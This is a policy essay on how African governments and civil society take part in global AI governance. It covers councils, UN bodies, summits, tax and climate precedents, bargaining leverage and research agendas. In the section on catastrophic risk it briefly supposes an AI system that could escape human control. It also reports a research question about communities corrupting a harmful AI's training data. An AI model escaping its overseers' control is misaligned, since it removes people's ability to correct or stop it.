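The Africa AI Council gives people outside government some say in representing African interests. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries and outside partners, started it, according to Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. AllAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* lists seven technology ministers, including Zimbabwe's, and eight independent members, including the Gates Foundation's director for Africa. Tech and Biz, a Nigerian news site, reports that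 Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the ITU selected the council from more than 400 applicants. The independents have a majority of one, but the bodies that chose them belong to governments or answer to them. A critic of Zimbabwe's cameras would also have to serve alongside the country's minister.

The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which has a different emphasis, appeared in October 2026. According to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, it will advise governments on technology rules, public participation, local languages, data ownership and the risks of AI to democracy. Whitehead (2026), in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa*, apparently describes the same council, links its work to Kenya's 2027 election and identifies the Kenyan investigative journalist John-Allan Namu as a member.

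A council like this can say things that ministers won't. Its name presents it as acting in the public's interest, but a name alone doesn't authorise it to speak for the public. Anyone who wants its advice should ask who picked the members, who pays for the work, and whether it publishes its internal disagreements. The Kenyan election will be an early test of its independence. If both the government and the opposition use AI to mislead voters, the council should be willing to criticise both.

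Some critics cannot safely join any public body. Organisers can take their evidence anonymously or let a trusted group abroad present it, though both options make the evidence harder to check. Organisers should also ask participants beforehand whether they want to be named in the report, because a published list of names can be used to target them.

### Tests for token participation

Well-chosen representatives may still have no influence. Suzanne Dovi distinguishes between attendance, voice (expressing a view) and voting (having the authority to affect the outcome). Token participation is usually limited to attendance, or to attendance and voice.

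The easiest thing to check is when participants were invited. If they join after an assessor has decided who counts and which data to use, they can argue only about details. Kenya opened its national AI policy to public comment, but most people could comment only late in the process. iAfrica reported that a committee expected substantial drafts by March 2026 and a final policy by June. Grace Githaiga, who leads the civil society network KICTANet, called public participation essential. The consultation was still running on 6 August, when a new student group formed to take part, according to CEMCA's *Kenya Strengthens Youth Participation in AI Governance through Commonwealth Student Community*. The delay gave more people a chance to respond, but the students were reviewing a draft that others had written.

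Participants' power over the draft matters more than the number of meetings. Those who write a chapter or vote on the final text have more influence than those who get ten minutes to speak. A veto may go too far, since it would let a few unelected people block a study or a law. A more modest option is to give participants the right to publish a dissent in the same document. An organiser who refuses even that is probably more interested in listing the participants' names than in hearing their views.

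Whether participants are paid affects who can afford to attend. Professors, officials and staff of large charities attend meetings on salary, while a trader in Kisumu loses two days' income. If a project pays a consultant in Brussels $800 a day and offers a moderators' organiser from Nairobi only the bus fare, it treats the organiser's knowledge as worth less than the consultant's. Payment can also lead participants to say what they think the project wants to hear. The project can limit this risk by fixing the fee in advance and paying it whatever the participant says.

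Participants also need to know what happened to their advice. CIPESA commented on Kenya's draft guidance notes on AI and emerging technologies, objecting that one of them omits Article 54 of the constitution, which protects people with disabilities, and lacks references to existing rules on children's data. The drafters can easily respond to points this specific, either by including them in the final version or by explaining in a sentence why not. A published table of comments and replies would let others judge the reasons. For a large consultation, the drafters could group similar comments and answer each group once.

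The hardest test is whether the result would have differed without the participants. In the call-centre case, a European team with no data on the Nairobi workers would report only the bank's gain. If a Kenyan workers' group then supplied pay records, and the workers' weighted loss turned that gain into a net loss, the group would clearly have changed the result. To allow such comparisons, the team should save a dated draft before the participants join and record each later change with its source.

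An unchanged result doesn't prove tokenism, because the participants may have agreed with the draft. Organisers can also plant an easy mistake for participants to correct, so a changed result doesn't always show influence. The record of objections helps in both cases because it shows whether participants asked for anything important and what they got. It is more useful when it covers several assessments. If an institution consulted Africans on ten assessments, they objected to the main finding in six, and the institution left all six findings unchanged, agreement is no longer a plausible explanation.

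## Taking part in governance bodies

African representatives who have a clear mandate, a fair fee and the right to publish a dissent can still achieve little if they sit on a body without power. Until recently, many countries had no seat. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN finding that 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. Every UN member state can now attend the Global Dialogue, which formally closes that gap. But none of the international AI bodies with African members can order a company to change, delay or withdraw a frontier model.

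### Powers and African seats

| Body | What it can do | African membership |
|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | Assess evidence | 8 of 40 experts |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Make recommendations | 8 of 40 members, including a co-chair |
| Global Dialogue | Hold discussions, which its co-chairs summarise | Open to every African UN member state |
| AI summits | Issue voluntary declarations | Varies; 11 African countries endorsed the 2026 declaration |
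| International network of AI safety institutes | Compare and improve methods of testing AI | Kenya |
| OECD | Adopt principles that governments may follow | No member states; Egypt has signed up to the AI principles |
| International standards bodies | Write technical standards, which laws and contracts can make compulsory | Several national bodies, including Kenya's |

The UN AI Panel summarises existing research in an annual report and can publish shorter thematic briefs in between. Its reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Its mandate excludes military AI. The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027.

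African governments have little control over what the Panel studies. Governments help choose the questions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and approve its summaries for policymakers. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a much looser link than this to the AI Panel, with a channel for guidance on administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any opening for government influence. The outcome protects the Panel from American as well as Kenyan government influence, but it also means that a Kenyan ministry cannot require the 2027 report to cover informal work. The ministry's best option is to raise the matter at the Global Dialogue, because the Panel plans to use the Dialogue's results in its thematic briefs.

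The ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026 to find practical ways to build trust in AI and spread its use. Africa has eight seats, according to *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026), and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, is a co-chair. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) says Africa has the largest contingent of policymakers on the Commission. The African members Munga names are Kagame, an African Union commissioner, the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and the phone company MTN. Most of these members hold government office, so people who distrust their governments may find few allies on the Commission.

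The Commission follows the model of an earlier one on broadband, which made more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years. That body closed in 2025 having missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online. The new Commission's business members may give it an advantage because they could pay for some of what it recommends, though it cannot make them do so.

Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argues that the Global Dialogue can set the agenda and develop norms that later reach a UN resolution. The Dialogue does not, however, regulate anyone or negotiate treaties. Its next session is due in New York in May 2027.

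Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024. Kenya joined before it had its own AI safety institute. The network's members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. They share methods for evaluating advanced AI, so Kenyan experts could argue for tests in Swahili or on mobile-money fraud, but the network cannot block a model that fails.

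The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has no African members, but its 2019 principles on AI have influenced laws elsewhere, including the EU's definition of an AI system. Senegal belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, a 44-country group that formed a partnership with the OECD in 2024.

Standards bodies deserve more attention. The main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by ISO and IEC, gives each participating country one vote, so Kenya's counts as much as Germany's. However, company engineers do much of the drafting, and helping to write a standard gives more influence than voting on the finished text. Separate European bodies write the detailed standards for the EU's AI Act. African countries have no vote in these bodies, but a Lagos firm selling software to a French hospital may have to meet their standards.

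### Where the binding decisions happen

The governments and companies that control frontier AI mostly set its rules among themselves. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, to which no African government is a party. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company that depends on federal contracts and export licences has strong reasons to keep such a promise, whatever its legal status.

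The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them could limit frontier AI more effectively than any UN resolution. Their presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

The European Commission's AI Office can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. African governments and firms can lobby EU institutions and respond to their consultations, but they have no vote in the Parliament or among the member states.

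Company boards can approve or stop the release of a model before any regulator sees it. The Nigerian-born investor Adebayo Ogunlesi has been on OpenAI's board since January 2025. His duties are to the company and its mission, and no African public chose him or can remove him.

Anyone planning to take part should therefore start from the decision they want to influence. Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants a year's notice before an American company withdraws a diagnostic model. The Global Dialogue cannot give it that, but the ministry could write the notice period into its contract or persuade American or European legislators to require one.

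### What African participants sought and obtained in Geneva

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis by Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. Gabon's digital minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, co-chaired the session on AI's opportunities and effects, and the organisers chose Linda Bonyo of the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi as a thematic chair, according to Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures* (2026).

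Most African governments presented AI as a development problem. The Group of 77 (G77), the bloc of 134 developing countries to which they belong, did the same in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). It asked for permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres, funded by voluntary contributions. allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reports that Senegal's minister also used the word "voluntary" when he read out a joint call for cooperation. Developing countries may have judged that compulsory contributions had no chance.

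Eswatini's prime minister asked for rules that regulators could enforce and audit, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening session. "Voluntary principles are important, but they are not enough," he said. Lesotho proposed a framework to help governments organise scattered public records so that AI systems could use them. Algeria complained that principles without mechanisms and measurable progress had achieved little.

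African experts outside government made more requests. Before the meeting, the African Observatory on Responsible AI asked for a global fund for computing power, travel money, sessions in African cities, and a public record of whose advice changed the outcome. It also wanted firm prohibitions based on human rights, ideally in a global convention.

The table compares some of these requests with what happened. The requests on interpretation, overlapping sessions and the environment come from another *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in April during preparations for the Dialogue.

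| Request | Result by the end of the Dialogue |
|---|---|
| A Global Fund for AI | Secretary-General António Guterres promised to send recommendations to the General Assembly |
| Lasting help with skills and institutions | More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network |
| Interpretation | The plenary had it in six languages |
| No overlapping sessions | The programme allowed two thematic sessions at once |
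| A place for the environment on the agenda | No theme of its own, though Guterres called on companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of their AI systems |
| A human rights convention with firm prohibitions | The co-chairs' summary supports human rights but starts no negotiations |

Requests that cost little were the most successful. Even the partial successes are weak evidence of African influence, since UN advisers had proposed a global fund in 2024 and Guterres already supported one. The co-chairs did record that countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it, a point developing countries had pressed throughout. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists this among four areas of "emerging convergence". That wording can help in future negotiations, but it does not fund computing equipment.

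Negotiating as a bloc left some African positions out of the joint statements. Ayalew and colleagues point out that neither the G77 statement nor the one Zambia read for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building mentions human rights. Yet Eswatini wanted algorithms to comply with human rights, and the African experts wanted a convention on them. An observer who relied on the bloc's text would have missed both positions. The legal analysis nevertheless identifies access to technology as the theme most likely to produce commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development and countries disagree about it less.

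Zambia's role also shows that a speaker's nationality can be a poor guide to whose interests a statement serves. The Group of Friends includes China, and the group's statement criticised unilateral economic measures and defended stable supply chains. American export controls harm China more directly than they harm Zambia, although African chip buyers would also benefit from looser rules.

Even ministers had little time to speak. The Republic of Congo's foreign minister described a new African AI research centre and had just turned to global consensus when the chair moved on to the next speaker. The G77 had warned in April that the plenary needed more time.

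### The India AI Impact Summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) reports that the hosts presented it as the first major AI summit in the Global South and that many speakers warned against letting a few countries hold all the power. African governments should have found this summit easier to influence than the earlier ones in Britain, South Korea and France.

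Few African leaders attended. Lillian Nalwoga of the digital rights group CIPESA counted two heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles, which together have about 1.4 million people. Ministers came from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Eleven African countries, about a fifth of the continent's states, endorsed the final declaration. Nalwoga also found that African researchers, business leaders and civil society groups had little part in the main sessions, although African start-ups exhibited their products.

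Nalwoga suggests that the organisers consulted Africans too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities. Cost, which she mentions as a general obstacle, is another possible reason. A government may also have seen no benefit in signing a text that committed nobody to anything. We cannot tell from the number of endorsements which of these explanations apply, because countries that objected and countries that sent nobody are both missing from the count.

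Being left out of the summit's preparations may matter more than not speaking at it. Rwanda co-chaired the working group on skills before the summit, which probably gave it more influence over the text than a speech would have. African civil society groups had no comparable position. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, will be a fairer test of African participation if its organisers publish the membership of the drafting groups as well as the list of speakers.

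### A common position

The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy covers skills and infrastructure, governance, investment and cooperation, and prioritizes agriculture, health, education and climate change. The African Union's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration* reports that a later AU meeting named AI a strategic priority for the continent. In April 2025, governments proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund in a declaration in Kigali. Munga reported in July 2026 that the fund had not yet started.

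Research ICT Africa wants African delegations to insist on the strategy as their common reference, so that they stop negotiating individually with stronger powers. But the strategy does not bind member states, and diplomats cannot propose a whole strategy as a treaty clause. They would first have to choose a few demands and draft the exact wording.

African states have a mixed record of acting together. The AU gained a permanent seat in the G20 in 2023, but Chatham House's *Africa must strengthen continental unity to boost its global influence* (2025) warns that African states often negotiate individually at the UN and the World Trade Organization. National leaders tend to prefer bilateral deals that produce results before the next election. The AU also has little money and decides slowly.

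A common position is safest when its demands help countries as different as Kenya and Malawi. Advance notice before a foreign supplier withdraws a model would protect both a Nairobi bank and a Lilongwe hospital, and so would safety tests in African languages. Governments could leave out subjects on which they compete, such as data-centre subsidies.

### Votes and allies

Africa's 54 UN member states have 28% of the votes in the General Assembly. If every country votes, a simple majority is 97 votes, so the African Group needs 43 more from other countries. The G77 has 134 members, five more than the 129 votes needed for a two-thirds majority, so it can pass almost any resolution if its members vote together. However, the Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind governments or companies.

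Kenya used that position when it negotiated for the G77 during the six months of talks that created the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue. All 193 member states accepted the result in August 2025. Mwaniki (2025), in *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*, reports that ambassadors had to step in several times to break deadlocks. Oweke, who led the G77's team, later described the resolution as vague and said governments had adopted it out of expediency because they could not agree on fuller principles. Developing countries obtained both institutions but gave up much of their influence over how one of them works.

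The Assembly was no longer unanimous in February 2026, when it appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. African states and their allies can win such a vote and still be unable to make the United States cooperate.

### Staff, money and visas

Many developing countries send small delegations. At the Dialogue, two thematic discussions could run at once, so a country with one expert could have missed up to half of them. The G77 had asked for travel support, which the UN resolution on the Dialogue provides for, and in April it was still asking about the organisers' progress.

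Sharing specialists would be cheaper than having every ministry hire its own. If a trip costs $5,000 per person, a government that sends two people to six AI meetings a year would spend $60,000 on travel alone. Four full-time negotiators working for the whole African Group, at $100,000 a year each, would cost about $7,400 per country. They could follow standards committees and draft text between meetings, which visiting officials rarely have time to do. Small countries would still need someone at home to check that the shared team was not simply following instructions from the South African, Egyptian or Kenyan government.

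Where a meeting is held affects who can attend. In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Bonyo objects that too many discussions of AI governance happen in Geneva. Moving the Dialogue to New York in 2027 makes visas a problem. In December 2025, the United States extended its visa restrictions to more African countries, including Nigeria and Malawi. The restrictions exempt diplomats travelling to the UN, but a content moderator or farmers' leader applying for an ordinary visitor visa could be refused. Online participation would help, though a remote speaker misses the conversations in which delegates bargain over wording.

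### Proposing text early

Organisers have usually settled the agenda by the time delegates give speeches. The G77 commented in April on proposed themes for a July meeting. If the next round keeps a similar timetable, African governments should have wording ready by about February 2027 to influence the May session.

Delegates can make a demand harder to evade by drafting specific text for it. A general call for "inclusive AI" will get agreement and nothing else. If a delegate instead proposes that companies taking part in the Dialogue report each year which African languages they used in safety evaluations, others would have to accept the sentence, change it or explain their refusal. *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a South African call for the General Assembly to commit countries to developing a framework. To turn that call into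 a negotiation, South Africa and its allies would need to propose a resolution that sets a deadline and assigns the work to a committee.

### The UN tax convention

African governments have already used these steps to bring international tax rules before the UN. Rich countries had led the writing of these rules for decades through the OECD. In 2015, an African panel chaired by the former South African president Thabo Mbeki estimated that Africa lost more than $50 billion a year through illicit financial flows, including tax abuse by companies. African finance ministers called for a UN tax convention in May 2022. Nigeria introduced a resolution for the African Group that autumn, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

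The Group met opposition the next year, when it proposed a convention. Britain tried to replace the word "convention" with weaker language and lost by 107 votes to 55. The main votes went as follows.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: begin work on a convention (committee) | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| August 2024: terms of reference (drafting committee) | 110 | 8 | 44 |
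| December 2024: open full negotiations (General Assembly) | 119 | 9 | 43 |

Between the first and second votes, most EU countries moved from opposing the talks to abstaining. They had failed to stop the process and had reason to stay involved. Ramy Youssef, an Egyptian, chaired the negotiations, some of which took place in Nairobi, so African officials gained influence over the procedure as well as votes.

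The African Group has changed where governments negotiate and what they discuss, but it has not yet changed what companies pay. Negotiators are due to finish the convention and two protocols in 2027. The United States, home to many large technology companies, has left the talks, and without it the treaty may raise much less money than its sponsors hoped.

### African negotiators in the climate talks

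African countries have negotiated as a group on climate change since 1995. UN climate conferences take decisions by consensus, which gives determined opponents of a text some power to delay it. In Barcelona in 2009, African delegates boycotted meetings until the chairs agreed to spend more time on rich countries' emissions targets. A month later in Copenhagen, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of an accord in a small meeting. South Africa had no mandate from the other African governments.

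Persistence brought a clearer success at the 2022 conference in Egypt, where African countries, small island states and the rest of the G77 won agreement on a fund for climate damage. Island states had proposed a similar scheme in 1991. By the end of the 2023 conference, donors had pledged roughly $700 million, while estimates of the annual damage in developing countries were in the hundreds of billions.

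African negotiators also repeatedly failed to get the conferences to recognise the continent's "special needs and circumstances". Other developing countries objected that they were vulnerable too. In 2024, the African group sought $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance for developing countries. It obtained a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 and a vaguer call to raise the full $1.3 trillion from all sources. The group's Kenyan chair, Ali Mohamed, called the result "too little, too late".

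### Where the comparison with AI fails

African governments have no power over the training of frontier AI elsewhere. Even if every African state ratified a convention on it, the convention would not stop a laboratory in California or Beijing unless the American or Chinese government joined. African governments do have power over part of the tax system. Nigeria can tax sales in Nigeria without American approval, so a tax treaty among willing countries could still have some effect.

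Poor countries have leverage in climate negotiations because emissions anywhere add to global warming, so rich countries need their cooperation to stop it. African governments lack this leverage over AI companies, which can train their next models without their help.

Another difficulty is that international agreements take years to reach. The tax convention is planned for completion twelve years after the Mbeki panel's estimate, and the climate damage fund was agreed 31 years after it was first proposed. AI developers release new models every few months, so a treaty that named today's systems or set a fixed limit on computing power could be out of date before it came into force.

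The precedents are more useful for securing money, evidence and institutions than for putting binding limits on frontier models. A majority in the General Assembly can create a fund, widen the UN AI Panel's mandate or move a session to Nairobi without permission from the countries with the most advanced AI. To get binding limits, African governments need allies inside those countries, or something to offer that the AI companies want.

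### Bargaining with minerals, markets, data and contracts

Some African officials might reasonably conclude that seats on governance bodies are a distraction. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that most developing countries risk depending on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. A government that controls data or minerals could directly demand something in return for access to them.

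The Democratic Republic of the Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled over the year. The country could do this because it dominates the cobalt market, whereas a copper exporter such as Zambia would lose customers to Chile or Peru. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so a shortage would hurt carmakers before AI laboratories. The Congolese government signed a minerals partnership with the United States that December, but its main concerns were security and investment.

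Large markets also give governments power. Nigeria's consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its treatment of users and their data. Meta warned that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram in the country, but kept them running after losing its appeal to a tribunal in April 2025. A company with tens of millions of Nigerian users has much to lose by leaving. It would lose little by leaving a small market like Malawi, so small countries have a reason to negotiate through regional blocs.

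Data can be dangerous to bargain with because it describes people who may not have agreed to the deal. In December 2025, Kenya signed a health agreement with the United States that included sharing health data. Within days, after a consumer group sued, the High Court in Nairobi suspended the transfer of personal data under the agreement. This gave patients a chance to object to the government offering their data as if the government owned it.

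Joint purchasing looks more promising. In 2021, African Union members jointly ordered 220 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, although deliveries came late. Suppose 20 health ministries each planned to spend $2 million a year on AI diagnosis. A supplier might ignore one ministry's request for tests in local languages but take it seriously as a condition of a joint contract worth $40 million a year. The ministries could also demand a year's notice before the supplier withdrew the product and keep patients' records under local control. However, they would have to agree on one product, and any failure would be more serious because all 20 countries would depend on the same supplier.

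Bilateral deals can undermine this kind of cooperation. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports on the competition for data centres and the attention AI received at a summit in Nairobi in May. A month later, African AI firms signed seven partnerships with Italian and other European companies in Bologna (Whitehead, 2026, *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna*). Such projects may arrive years before any UN fund. But if Kenya and Rwanda compete for the same data centre, its owner can ask each for lower taxes and cheaper electricity than the other has offered.

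Bargaining and formal participation can support each other. A ministry with a large contract to award has more influence in a standards committee, and it can draw on a published standard instead of drafting every clause of the contract itself. Governments with neither minerals nor large markets depend more on their votes at the UN.

### Regulating at home

A national law can reach companies faster than a treaty can. Nigeria is drafting an AI law, and existing laws already have some force. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the company behind Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyes, to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans, and the court did not need any international body to agree.

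Tombe and Kilungu argue that global governance is necessary but not enough, because people suffer harm in particular places and need local institutions to stop it. They also point out that a stronger state does not always make people safer. After Kenya's tax protests in June 2024, the national human rights commission recorded 82 detentions, and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025. A government that uses AI against its critics cannot be trusted to police itself. Research ICT Africa therefore wants independent authorities that can investigate ministries as well as companies.

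National law works best for regulating how people use AI within a country. It can stop a hospital from installing a faulty system, but it cannot stop a foreign laboratory from building a dangerous one. Armies and militias in Sudan already use drones against civilians, and a neighbouring country's laws will not stop autonomous versions from crossing the border. Tombe and Kilungu recommend that the African Union join the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where countries could agree on a binding treaty.

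### Should the AI powers handle catastrophic risk alone?

If an AI system could help someone cause a pandemic, or could escape human control, delay might lead to deaths in Africa and elsewhere. A few governments and companies could act on secret evidence within days, while a conference of 193 countries would need months to agree on an agenda, and its members might leak the details of a dangerous capability. Nuclear arms control provides some evidence in favor of negotiating in small groups. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban atmospheric nuclear tests after less than two weeks of final talks, and more than 100 other countries later joined.

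The same powers had spent years in failed negotiations before those two weeks, so excluding everyone else did not make the process quick. American and Chinese leaders dominate AI because each fears the other will gain an advantage, and the same fear may make them hesitate to restrain it. That fear would remain whether or not Kenya took part.

A small group may also solve only the problems it recognises. Losses large enough to ruin an African economy would fall below the disaster thresholds that American companies use. Governments that negotiated only within a small group could adopt similar thresholds, or they could prevent misuse by cutting off most foreign users. If they cut off those users, an African clinic would lose a useful system because of a risk it had no part in creating.

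Small groups have a stronger case for acting alone when the decision is to stop something. If American and Chinese officials learn that a model can design a pathogen, they should halt its release without waiting for the UN. They have a weaker case for deciding alone who may use advanced AI afterwards, what counts as an acceptable loss, or who pays for protection. Those decisions are less urgent and depend on facts that African governments and researchers know better.

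An agreement could let the AI powers impose an emergency halt for 90 days. They would have to tell other governments what they had stopped and, as far as security allowed, why. Any longer restriction on foreign users would need a review that included countries without frontier laboratories, and the African Group would choose the African members. The reviewers could not force the United States or China to reopen access, but they could publish an estimate of what the restriction was costing hospitals, farmers and firms, and propose exemptions.

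## Setting research agendas

To know what African hospitals and farmers were losing because of a restriction on advanced AI, reviewers would need studies of how those hospitals and farmers used it. Such studies would exist only if someone had thought of the question years earlier, found funding and persuaded a journal that the answer mattered.

### Who decides what researchers study

Funders narrow the choice of research questions by announcing what they will pay for. Senior researchers publish agendas, lists of open questions that show younger colleagues which topics could lead to invitations and jobs. Editors and referees then decide which answers are important enough to publish.

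Even researchers who care about Africa can concentrate on a few of its countries. The economist Obie Porteous collected 27,000 economics articles about African countries from 2000 to 2019. Of those in the five most prestigious journals, 65% concerned Kenya, South Africa, Ghana, Uganda and Malawi, where 16% of the continent's people live. Population, peace, tourist arrivals and English as an official language accounted for most of the variation in the number of articles per country. An economist modelling AI will probably find more published work on Malawi than on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has about five times as many people.

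Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, cite an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. This makes it hard for African groups to run the large automated tests that safety institutes elsewhere run on frontier models. Ireri and colleagues suggest applying for free computing time from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. This would let the work start, but evaluators who need a developer's credits to test its models have a reason to avoid reporting results that make the developer look bad.

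### The economics agenda and its successors

In 2024, after a workshop in California, Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal circulated a draft list of 16 questions about the economics of transformative AI. Poor countries come up mainly under geopolitics. The economists ask when productivity gains would favour early adopters, and how AI might change the competitive position of emerging economies. They also ask what a country with little technology of its own could do to avoid being pushed aside, whether aid or technology sharing would help, and how a wider gap would affect migration. They propose tracking terms of trade and differences in output per head.

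These questions suit African economies well, but the draft does not mention Africa or informal work. Its discussion of safety nets starts with benefits tied to a job, such as unemployment insurance, and covers how to adapt them. Most workers in Malawi have no such benefits to adapt, so an official there faces a different problem.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) regrouped the questions into nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, how income is shared, who makes decisions, economic rivalry between countries, the spread of information, the dangers of AI, people's well-being, and how to manage the transition. There is still no separate challenge for poor countries. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published the agenda in 2026.

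At a conference in September 2025, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek also asked contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and to work out what follows in their own fields. Their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarises the sixteen resulting studies. One, by Athey and Morton, models countries that import AI. AI can displace workers there, and a few powerful foreign suppliers can then charge high prices, which reduces what everyone's income can buy. The importing country can end up worse off even though AI raises productivity. Another study, by Manning and Aguirre, counts 7.2 million American workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI and who would struggle to adapt. With the data now available, nobody could produce a comparable count for most African countries.

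A few people have greatly influenced this field. All three economists helped edit the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, a collection of 21 essays on transformative AI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In July 2026, with Tom Cunningham, they organised a public statement calling for more research on AI's economic effects, which sixteen Nobel laureates signed (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). If the original list had included a question about market traders, some of that attention might have gone to them.

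Some work on AI-driven growth does cover poor countries. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of AI safety work, has published a model of how this growth would spread from leading economies to lagging ones. It takes its growth rate for a fully automated economy, about 18% a year, from the simulation by Korinek and Suh. The simulation is a sensible source for the leading economies, but relying on it carries an early choice to model the United States into later work on other countries.

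### Twelve questions from Abu Dhabi

A different group met in December 2025 at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, ahead of the AI summit in India. Specialists proposed questions in groups by field, reworked them in mixed teams and voted for a final twelve, which they published as AI4GS's *AI for the Global South*. Of the 44 contributors, three work at African institutions (the universities of Pretoria, Cape Town and Yaoundé) and four are from Microsoft's research laboratory in India. Microsoft also sponsored the meeting and helps fund the programme behind the economics conference.

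The participants asked what would improve the position of informal workers, and how to measure an AI product's effects before the product changes. They wanted researchers to judge language systems by whether people can complete a task with them, and to ask whether developers could build such systems from speech alone. Finally, they asked how communities could disrupt a harmful AI system, for example by corrupting its training data, though they acknowledged that such methods could also do harm.

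| Subject | Economics draft, 2024 | Global South list |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and trade in poor countries | Direct questions | Mentioned as a risk to development |
| Taxes and safety nets | How to reform systems built on wages | Rights and benefits for platform and informal digital workers |
| Informal work | Missing | A question of its own |
| Languages and speech | Missing | A question of its own |
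| Control over data | Missing | A question of its own |
| Human extinction | How to weigh the risk against growth | Mentioned in the question on disrupting AI |
| Who does the research | Economists, with other disciplines | A network led from the Global South |

The Abu Dhabi list leaves out most of what the economic models found important, including interest rates and investors moving their money abroad. Neither list has a question about how to weigh a Malawian's loss against an American's gain. The second list is also not specific to Africa. The twelve questions cover both Uganda and Indonesia, although AI4GS point out that AI could affect workers quite differently in the two countries.

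### Five proposals for AI safety in Africa

Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers and practitioners, wrote an agenda for the continent itself. They make five proposals:

- governments base AI rules on human rights, starting with the people most vulnerable to harm;
- Africa sets up its own AI safety institute;
- schools, universities and civil society groups teach people about AI and its dangers;
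- researchers build an early-warning system for fake content and organised disinformation, with standard tests in more than 25 African languages;
- the African Union holds a yearly forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would test models built in Africa, study risks on the continent and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The forum would publish an annual report on incidents and gaps in governance, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users. Negotiation could prove the most valuable task because governments have more bargaining power together, as they do in joint purchasing.

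Segun and colleagues cite the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, as evidence of need. Its researchers looked for three kinds of activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI: government policy, government action and the work of other organisations. They found at least one kind in 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed (26.8%), and all three only in Kenya.

This share is probably higher now, because the researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy. They also required little evidence to count a country as active. Part of Kenya's evidence is a passage in its digital master plan about the need for a future AI plan that ensures safety. A country could therefore count as active even if nobody there had ever tested an AI system.

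The early-warning system could also be used to monitor political opposition, a risk the proposal does not resolve. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for dangerous content in real time, and the authorities could act on its alerts. The same paper describes fears of surveillance by the governments of Zimbabwe and Uganda. A tool that detects incitement in Luganda could detect an opposition campaign just as quickly, so who runs the system matters as much as its accuracy. One option is to give the alerts to journalists and an independent election body before the police.

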